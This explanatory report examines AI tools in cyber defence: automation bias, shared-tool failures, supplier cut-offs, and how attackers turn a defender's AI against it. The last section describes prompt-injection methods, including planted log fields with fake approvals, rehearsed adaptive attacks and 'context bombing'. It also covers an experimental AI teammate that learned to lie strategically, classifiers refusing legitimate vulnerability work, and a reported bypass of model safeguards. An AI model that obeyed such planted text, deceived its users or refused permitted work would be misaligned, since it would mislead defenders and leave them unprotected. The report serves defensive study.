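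Hawley also traces the Army's trust in the automatic mode to the 1991 Gulf War. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles left too little time for people to control each step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds. The Army was proud of the result and, in his view, became complacent. He says he urged caution in 1992, without success. If he is right, the over-reliance was as much a policy as a failing of individual operators.

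### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three shortfalls: the systems for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) performed very poorly, air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky, and Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks better than the war it was in. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but these were two of the 11 targets it fired at. The share was high because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, and the same base-rate problem makes most security alarms false.

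The board recommended fixing IFF, sharing more information and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. An earlier Army briefing had advised crews to operate Patriot manually and to set aside safe areas for friendly aircraft, according to GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). British commanders expanded the inquiry's recommendations to include a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. In December 2004 the U.S. Army said it had changed hardware, software and tactics.

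More manual control can make a defense less effective. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none caused damage or deaths. Crews that approved every shot might not match that record against a larger attack, such as the one in the 20-drone example.

### Reliance and knowledge of AI

Experiments can separate the effects of over-reliance from those of faulty radios and missing codes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simplified version of the Patriot crew's problem to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with the features partly or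 fully hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Whether the suggestion was right was random.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant a single score for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. After AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with middling scores and fell to 16% among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

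The curve is plausible, but it measures how often people changed their answers, whether or not the change was a mistake. Even with no time limit, participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given about 50%. For someone who can't do the task, deferring to an AI that has "undergone extensive testing and training" is reasonable. The low rate at the top of the AI-knowledge index is also less certain than the rest of the curve, since the index ran to 0.86 and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Knowledge of AI wasn't randomly assigned either, so something else about the more knowledgeable participants could explain the difference.

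People's confidence in their own ability also seemed to matter. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This partly supports Bainbridge's concern about skill, because an operator who has lost the ability to do a task may also become more willing to defer to the AI.

### West Point cadets

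The same experiment with future army officers gave a more encouraging result. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could have seen this for themselves, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. (The headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they seem to count rounds with right advice in the total.)

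Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. But the public had taken the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets were students identifying pictures for a tiny amount of course credit, not officers in a war. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

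The figures for rejecting good advice are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that this was far more common than following wrong advice. But the cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 we would expect if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 × 5 × 4/9). If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received advice that agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

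Arithmetic supports this reading. If the advice is right half the time, even someone who guesses will get correct advice that contradicts their first answer in only 25% of rounds. For cadets who are right 77% of the time, the figure is 0.23 × 0.5, or about 12%. True rejections of good advice can't be more common than that, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often people reject it.

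Rejecting correct advice can also be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. Telling every crew to trust its computer less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have prevented this shootdown.

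### Remedies and what they cost

Operators should rely on a tool more when it is more likely to be right, so one remedy is to show them how confident it is. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The young civilians made almost no distinction between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the advice was right or wrong by chance under both descriptions, so heeding the label gave the cadets no advantage. The result shows that a label can change how much people rely on a tool, which helps only if the label is accurate.

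Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. Everyone in both aircraft experiments did this, yet wrong advice still changed some of their answers. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much this order helps. Deciding first does leave a record of the analyst's own answer, which a manager can use to work out how often the tool corrected the analyst and how often it misled them.

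Operators who decide every case themselves before consulting the tool can cancel its benefit. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their work.

Managers can also plant test cases with known answers. Planted errors in Microsoft's phishing trial showed that analysts accepted "harmless" verdicts too readily. The method can therefore detect over-reliance, but this result doesn't show that it reduces it. To detect errors of omission, some of the tests have to be attacks that the tool has not flagged. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling analysts straight after each test that it was planted might prevent this loss of trust. Bainbridge was also sceptical of making operators keep a log to hold their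 attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing them. A compulsory tick-box beside each AI verdict could fail for the same reason.

Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by taking manual control for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impractical. A security analyst could investigate real alarms without AI for an hour, while an air defence crew would need a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses.

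An invented example gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose an alarm takes an analyst ten minutes by hand and six with the tool, and reading the tool's advice after deciding alone adds a minute to the ten. In an eight-hour shift, the analyst could handle:

| Way of working | Real alarms handled |
|---|---|
| No tool | 48 |
| Tool on every alarm | 80 |
| Decide first on every alarm | 44 |
| Decide first on one alarm in ten | 74 |
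| Four planted cases per shift | 76 |
| One hour per shift without the tool | 76 |

Deciding first on every alarm is slower than having no tool. Combining the three lighter measures leaves time for about 67 alarms per shift, about one-sixth fewer than using the tool on everything. That loss seems acceptable in a centre that can keep up with its queue, but less so where unread alarms pile up, because some of the 13 alarms nobody reaches may be real attacks. Four planted cases per shift add up to 100 in 25 shifts, enough to estimate an analyst's catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

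None of this helps much once an operator has only a minute to act. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. An air force at war may not have that choice, but it can prepare more beforehand. With narrower criteria, the missing IFF codes and a direct link to headquarters, the Patriot crew would have had much better evidence in the same minute.

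## What happens when many defenders depend on the same AI system?

When many defenders depend on one AI system, a fault in it or a loss of access to it affects all of them at about the same time. The average organisation may still be safer, because a good shared tool can fail less often than many poor ones. But when the shared tool does fail, many organisations have to recover at once. Adding a second AI model helps less than expected, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

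### Common-cause failure

In 2003, two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a US Navy jet for a missile. They probably relied on much the same radar data and software, so their agreement was weak evidence that it was a missile. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several protections fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or a model. Such a failure can defeat a defence that would survive the loss of any single component.

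Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of attacks. Now suppose that 30% of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as a log that neither detector receives. Those attacks, 3% of the total, get past both. The other misses, 7% for each detector, coincide by chance in 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5% of cases, so the pair misses about 3.5%. If m is each detector's miss rate and b is the share of misses with a common cause, then:

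both miss = b·m + [(1 − b)·m]²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two detectors both miss | Three detectors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 6.2% | 6.0% |

Adding a third detector helps a lot if the detectors' misses are independent, but very little if 30% of them have a common cause. More detectors with the same blind spot would never bring the combined miss rate below 3%. Giving the original two detectors the missing log would cut it to about 0.5%.

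Sharing a tool between organisations raises a different problem, because one failure can affect all of them at once. Suppose 100 organisations use separate tools, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one organisation a year has a failure. If all 100 share one tool with the same 1% chance, the average is still one a year, but all 100 have a failure together about once a century and none do in the other years. With separate tools, the chance of five or more failures in a year is about 0.3%, and the chance of 100 is effectively zero.

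The equal averages don't account for recovery time. If specialists can restore five organisations a day, an organisation that fails alone is running again within a day. If all 100 fail at once, the last one waits 20 days and the average wait is 10.5 days, so the shared tool leads to about ten times as many lost days. An organisation choosing a tool has little reason to consider this, because its own choice barely changes the queue.

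### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, one faulty update made more than 8 million Windows computers restart in a loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update came from CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of intrusion. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the update was a configuration file meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and that the company released it at 04:09 UTC as part of its regular operations.

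Falcon works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives it wide access to the computer. The Independent reports that the update involved 21 input fields where Falcon expected 20. A mismatch like that in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while in an ordinary program it might close only one window. CrowdStrike checked such files with a program before release, but that program also had a bug.

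Computers that keep restarting may not stay on long enough to download a repair, so technicians had to fix many of them by hand, one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that many were back within hours. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors (copies of Falcon) online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was close to complete. But this figure counts computers in contact with CrowdStrike, and an airline may take longer to get its passengers home than to get its computers back online.

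An ordinary programming error caused the outage, and no language model was involved. The outage is still a precedent because Falcon, like other security software, needed deep access to catch intruders, and a mistake in software with that access can do as much damage as an intruder could. A company could have lost its main server and its spare in the same minute if both ran Falcon.

How far the precedent applies to an AI tool depends on the tool's permissions. The Companion, the assistant that analysts tried at a university operations centre, had read-only access, so a bad update would have produced bad reports but left the laptops running. The same kind of update to an agent that can disconnect laptops could cut off thousands of them. A shared AI failure could also be harder to notice than 8 million crashed computers. If an update made an AI tool label one kind of intrusion harmless, the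 computers would keep running and analysts would see fewer alarms.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Defenders might use models from several companies as a precaution, but different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, using their existing answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

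More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the researchers' regression for the smaller leaderboard, a pair's agreement was about two percentage points higher if the models had the same maker, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, the maker mattered somewhat more than accuracy (6.6 points compared with 5). A buyer who picks the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

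Buyers can't always tell from the label whether two models will make the same mistakes. On about 22% of the questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A security team that bought both for a second opinion would have received nearly the same opinion from each.

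Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the correct answer. Exam questions are also very different from network logs. A model judging an alarm has only two options, real or false, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and a defender needs to know how often that happens.

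Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between two models' errors and 0.41 between people's and a model's. These correlations allow a rough estimate of how often two detectors would miss the same attack. If they held for two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks, two models would both miss 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.09 = 6.4% of attacks, and a person and a model would both miss 4.7%. If the errors were independent, either pair would both miss only 1%.

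Shared errors also make one model unreliable for checking another. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated every model less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A manager who uses a second AI to estimate how often the first misses attacks should expect the estimate to be too low, and needs some cases with known answers to correct it.

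Tools can share an error without sharing a model if they draw on the same data. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the videoconferencing company MeetingTV against the security company Koi, which had published a report linking MeetingTV's websites to a Chinese hacking operation. MeetingTV alleges that the link was hallucinated. Koi later removed one of MeetingTV's web addresses from the report and said it had found no evidence of a connection. MeetingTV's chief executive says that several security products still block his company. If he is right, seemingly independent products copied the same error and kept it after Koi's correction.

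### When everyone picks the best tool

Sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when the algorithm never breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows this with a mathematical model of hiring. Each company does better by using the most accurate algorithm to rank applicants. But if all of them use it, they all pass over the same good applicants. Companies judging separately, though less accurately, would have noticed some of them. This doesn't always happen, but Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the conditions for it hold in a wide range of standard models.

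Searching shared software for flaws is a fairly close parallel. Suppose two companies search an open-source program containing 100 flaws. If both use a tool that finds the same 60 each time, they find 60 between them. If they use different tools that each find only 50, and what one finds is independent of what the other finds, they find 75 between them. Each company would still prefer the better tool for itself. In June 2026, Axios reported that Aisle, a security company that combines several models, had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found one. This is only one batch of flaws in one program, but it fits the idea that a different tool can find flaws that the most famous one misses.

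The comparison with hiring is weaker for alarms. Companies compete for the same applicants, but an analyst at one hospital doesn't directly benefit when another hospital's tool catches a different intrusion, unless the two hospitals share what they find.

Later theoretical work suggests less cause for concern. In the hiring market that *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses, sharing an algorithm does not seem to threaten overall welfare much. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a single shared tool can combine several models. Such a tool can at least match a market of separate tools by reproducing their decisions. In the paper's comparisons, it did slightly better than separate tools and clearly better than one shared model.

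Combining models addresses the worry about average quality well, and security companies like Aisle already build tools this way. It helps less with outages, because all of a tool's customers still depend on the same company and the same updates, however many models the tool combines. The mathematical analysis of hiring also doesn't account for 100 organisations waiting for the same repair crew.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

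Defenders can lose access to an AI tool even when it works perfectly. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months to phase out existing systems. According to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the dispute behind the order arose because Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic also wanted limits on Claude's use in autonomous weapons.

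On 5 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that military contractors could do no business with the company, but the designation was narrower. Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that it barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the military, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they could keep using it in other work.

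The military relied heavily on Claude. Until shortly before its designation as a supply-chain risk, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Users there therefore had no other supplier to switch to. Reuters also cites a source who said the military was using the technology in its operations in Iran.

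In practice the cut-off was incomplete. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview and that the military was expanding its use of the company's tools. The need for a good cybersecurity tool seems to have outweighed the order.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should control a tool that defenders rely on. The Pentagon said that a supplier that restricts lawful uses is inserting itself into the chain of command. Amodei replied, in Fortune (2026), that Anthropic's exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Whoever is right, a commander who depends on one supplier can lose the tool if either the supplier or the commander's own government forbids its use.

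### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was for a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

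The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW reports that some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure had received permission to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. In the meantime, defenders were in quite different positions:

| Who | What they lost | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | Fable 5 | Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors |
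| Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview, in at least some cases |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The Glasswing access it had been invited to take up | Models on general sale |
| Parts of the NSA | Mythos 5 | Perhaps earlier versions |

The first row is based on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said that the order did not affect its other models. The information on Glasswing and ENISA comes from Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The NSA's position is the least certain. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relied on two anonymous sources and cited a journalist who said an official had told him that the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos. Red teams are authorised testers who try to break into their own organisation's systems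 to find weaknesses it can fix.

As far as these accounts show, defenders lost their strongest tool for finding flaws and staging test break-ins, but those who watch for intrusions were hardly affected. The suspension was a mild test because both models had been out for only three days when the order came, so almost nobody had time to build their daily work around them. The same order could do far more harm if it applied to a model that thousands of operations centres had used for a year.

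More than 100 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they argued defenders need such models to fix flaws before attackers find them, and that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. Defenders lost less to the extent that the second argument is true. Many signatories run companies that sell security products and may want the models for those products.

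For easy flaws, Anthropic's tests support the second argument. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration attack in the Amazon report. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and the downloadable models all failed Hacktron's later test with the PHP flaws. Defenders could probably replace the suspended models for routine checks, but the replacements would probably do much worse on the hardest flaws.

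### Refusals

Defenders can also lose part of a tool while the rest of it keeps working. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look dangerous. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The blocked requests include those to find security vulnerabilities, which is how attackers start but is also part of defenders' everyday work.

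To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, but it hasn't said how many more, so outsiders can't judge how much legitimate work this disrupts. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users receive a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is much better for a defender than no answer.

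A stricter classifier reaches every customer at once, as a faulty update does, but its effect probably varies with users' experience. At William & Mary's contest, people new to AI received most of the refusals, so a small organisation without specialists may lose more of the tool's help than a large one would.

### What a fallback can replace

A second supplier helps most against ordinary outages. An AI service that is unavailable 1% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If a defender used two such services and their outages were independent, both would be down at once for less than an hour a year. If 30% of the outages had a shared cause, such as a failure at a cloud provider that hosts both, that would rise to about 27 hours.

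A government can also limit access to several companies' models at once. In the same month as the order against Anthropic, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, according to Axios. A defender outside the United States who had signed up with both companies as a precaution might have had trouble getting the newest model from either.

Switching suppliers also takes practice. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* expected automation bias to increase for a while, because people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the replacement made different ones. She thought the heaviest users would have the most trouble, since they had learned Claude's weaknesses best. A contract with a second supplier is therefore more useful if analysts use that supplier's model on some real alarms every week.

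No supplier or government can withdraw an open model that runs on the defender's own computers. The university's Companion ran this way. Such models are weaker on hard problems, and defenders have to maintain them. If thousands of organisations download the same model, they also still share its errors. Local models seem most useful as a reserve for summarising tickets and looking up addresses, where a somewhat weaker model still saves time.

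Staged updates limit the damage from a bad release. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 machines would have crashed instead of more than 8 million. Waiting leaves computers exposed when an update protects against an attack already under way, as the PHP patches did. But the CrowdStrike file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would have done very little harm. When the update is a new version of an AI model, someone has to test that it still catches known attacks, as well as watch whether the first computers crash.

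Working by hand is the last resort, and it requires spare staff as well as skills that drills can preserve. In the last section's example, an analyst handled 80 alarms in a shift with the tool and 48 without it. Suppose that 76 alarms arrive per shift. One shift without the tool leaves 28 unread. Once the tool returns, the analyst can clear only four extra alarms per shift, so catching up takes seven shifts. After 18 shifts without the tool, the backlog is 504 alarms and takes 126 shifts to clear. A centre that has cut its staff to match the tool's speed can cope with a day's outage but can hardly cope with a suspension like Fable 5's, unless it decides in advance which alarms to leave unread.

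### When sharing one tool is safer

Small organisations may still be better off with one well-maintained tool than with many weak ones. At least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Verizon figures cited by Axios. Few such companies can afford to use the most advanced models regularly. Shared protection can reach them without any effort on their part, as Cloudflare's filters against the PHP attacks did.

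Whether sharing is safer depends partly on how fast everyone can recover. Suppose that 100 small charities each run a cheap tool, and ten of them a year lose a day to a failure, at different times. A better, shared tool would reduce that to two a year but has a 1% annual chance of failing for all 100 at once. Counting failures, the shared tool wins easily, with an average of three a year instead of ten. Counting lost days, the result depends on the repair crew:

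| Arrangement | Average days lost per year, all charities |
|---|---|
| Separate cheap tools | 10 |
| Shared tool, five charities restored a day | 12.5 |
| Shared tool, ten charities restored a day | 7.5 |

At five a day, the rare shared failure lasts long enough to cancel the benefit of sharing, but at ten a day sharing is clearly better. The charities could therefore accept the shared tool and focus on recovering from its failure, for example by keeping offline backups and making sure someone on site knows how to switch it off.

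## Can an attacker turn the defender's AI against them?

Attackers can mislead a defensive AI tool by planting text in the material it reads, and in some tests attackers have made the tool run their code. Protections make this much harder but don't rule it out, so the damage depends largely on what the tool can do without a person's approval. A shared tool can also fail by accident, but an attacker can choose when it fails and which intrusion it misses.

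Few other programs on a network are as useful to an intruder as a defensive AI tool. The tool has to read what attackers write, because the evidence of an attack is in emails, logs and unfamiliar code. It often has access to many machines, and its users tend to trust its output.

### From planted text to a wrong summary

Suppose an intruder sends a web server a request to probe for a weakness. The server logs the request, including fields the sender fills in. In one field, the intruder has written a fake note from the security team saying the traffic is approved. The AI assistant later adds the log entries to its prompt, alongside its real instructions. It summarizes the traffic as routine, and the analyst closes the alarm. If the assistant could also change accounts, the planted text might instead lead it to unlock one.

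An attacker can do this through prompt injection. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a careless program runs it. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation because it receives everything as one sequence and predicts what comes next. David C thinks that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

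Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured the problem in security logs. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, artificial logs in which the malicious entries contained planted text. They tried four kinds of text on three tasks with four levels of defence, using 120 malicious entries for each of the 48 combinations. The averages come from the paper, and the other columns pick out whichever kind of text worked best:

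| Defence | Average success | Best attack on classifying | Best attack on summarising | Best attack on recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields labelled as untrusted | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and a filter for suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and a fixed set of permitted answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages make the defences look stronger than they are, because two of the four kinds of text rarely or never worked and a real attacker would stop using them. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never changed a classification, although a simulator based on earlier research had predicted that they would succeed 92% of the time without defences. False claims of authority and imitations of the log's own formatting worked far more often. The fixed set of answers was the best defence on average,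 but the most successful attack on classification worked about twice as often against it as against labels alone.

Summaries were the weakest point. When attackers succeeded in manipulating one, it usually left out the attack or played it down. It seldom called the attack harmless, so software that looked only for a "harmless" label would miss the problem.

Classifying each entry separately may be safer than the table suggests, since an intrusion usually leaves several entries. If an intrusion leaves five entries and planted text has a 33% chance of hiding each one, the chance of hiding all five is 0.33⁵, or about 0.4%. The true chance is probably higher, because this calculation assumes independent results and text that fools the model once will probably fool it again.

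Human review offers limited protection, because analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial were worst at catching false "harmless" verdicts.

### Attackers who rehearse

Pandey and Bhujang used fixed texts, but an attacker can revise a text that fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 web tasks. The original texts succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any agent. With up to 64 attempts per task, revised texts succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant agent and 95% against the least resistant. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap when it tested published defences on a small model. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. A supplier that quotes only results for fixed texts is probably understating the risk.

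The attackers in these tests could see whether each attempt had worked. Someone who plants text in a company's logs normally can't see the summary the AI produces. However, they may be able to buy the same product and test their text on their own copy, where the company's analysts wouldn't see the attempts. Text that works there might work against every other customer too.

Better models make rehearsal more expensive. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks on the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13% of the time within 150 queries and 34% at the largest budget tested. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut attack success about tenfold on another model. The attacks that still succeeded took an average of 227 queries instead of 109, and cost $34.90 instead of $5.92. That increase might deter an attacker who needs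 a new text for each of thousands of small targets, but not one going after a valuable target such as a bank.

Many of the remaining attacks presented the unwanted action as a necessary step in the user's task. On one benchmark, the agent also finished the user's task correctly in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

### Evasion, corrupted data and compromised software

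Attackers can also design an input that a detector won't flag, without getting the tool to obey any instruction. An old example is copying files slowly enough to stay below an alarm threshold. A newer method exploits language models' refusal of some requests. According to The Indian Express' *What is context bombing*, the security company Socket found an attack whose planted text asked for instructions for nuclear or biological weapons and was meant to shut down AI-assisted analysis of the malware. Another company, Check Point, found a similar prototype.

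An attacker only needs the defender's AI to refuse to analyze a file if the defender's system treats files without a verdict as harmless. Neither discovery shows how often the trick works in practice. But defenders have used much the same trick to stop attacking agents, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), so current models are clearly susceptible. Sending every refused file to an analyst would keep the system from treating it as harmless, but would also let attackers fill the analyst's queue.

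Corrupting a tool's data works more slowly. An attacker adds false examples to the data that trains the tool, or false entries to the lists it consults. MeetingTV's complaint against Koi suggests how widely a wrong entry can spread even when nobody planted it. An attacker would want the opposite error, with every product listing a malicious address as safe. Analysts' corrections can also mislead a tool. At the university where analysts closed alarms about students' tunnels as harmless, a tool that learned from those decisions would usually be right, but it would also clear an intruder who used the same kind of tunnel.

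An attacker can also get in through the tool's own software, so that a routine security check ends with the attacker's program running on the defender's machine. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, planted text in the files of an open-source library and asked AI agents to assess the library's security. The agents ran a malicious program that came with the library. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reports that the same attack worked unchanged on three Anthropic models and one from OpenAI, all running in modes where software, not the user, approves commands.

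That attack began as prompt injection, but an attacker who got into a supplier's update system wouldn't need to mislead a model. The CrowdStrike outage suggests how quickly a bad update could spread.

AI Now advises against using AI agents for cyber defence at all. Its demonstration doesn't quite support that, because it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. A successful attack might also be tolerable on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing. The demonstration is still a good reason not to let an agent examine strangers' code on a machine that holds passwords.

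### A teammate that learned to lie

Corrupted data or software could turn a team's AI assistant against it. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested what such an assistant could do to the people who rely on it. Seventy-five university students played a trivia game in 25 teams of three, each team with an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the players answered a question alone, saw the AI's answer, discussed it, and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answers they trusted. The team scored the points it had placed on correct answers, then learned which answers were correct.

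For the first ten rounds, the AI was honest and right 75% of the time. For the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score. It used a model of how people's trust changes to work out when it could do the most damage by lying without losing too much influence. When it lied, it sided with the team's most accurate player so far, if that player was wrong in that round.

One version of the AI used a simple psychological model of trust, and the other used a small neural network trained on earlier games. Paper Notes' *Learning to Lie*, a third-party summary of the version of the paper published in 2026, puts the drop in score at 15% for the first and 24% for the second, though only the second drop was statistically significant. Players came to distrust the AI too late to avoid the damage, and they didn't shift their trust towards their best teammate. When language models divided the points in place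 of the players in replays of the same games, they also scored significantly worse under attack.

Part of the drop may reflect the loss of a good adviser. The published accuracy figures suggest that players got about 42% of questions right in the honest rounds. If they gave a quarter of their points to an AI that was right 75% of the time, the team would score 0.75 × 42% + 0.25 × 75%, or about 50% of the points available. Without any AI it would score 42%, which is 16% lower. The experiment had no teams without an AI, so it can't show how much worse a lying assistant is than no assistant.

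The game also favored the attacker because the AI learned after every round who had been right, which an attacker in a real network would rarely know. But analysts often don't learn who was right either, so they might take much longer than the students to notice that something was wrong. Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

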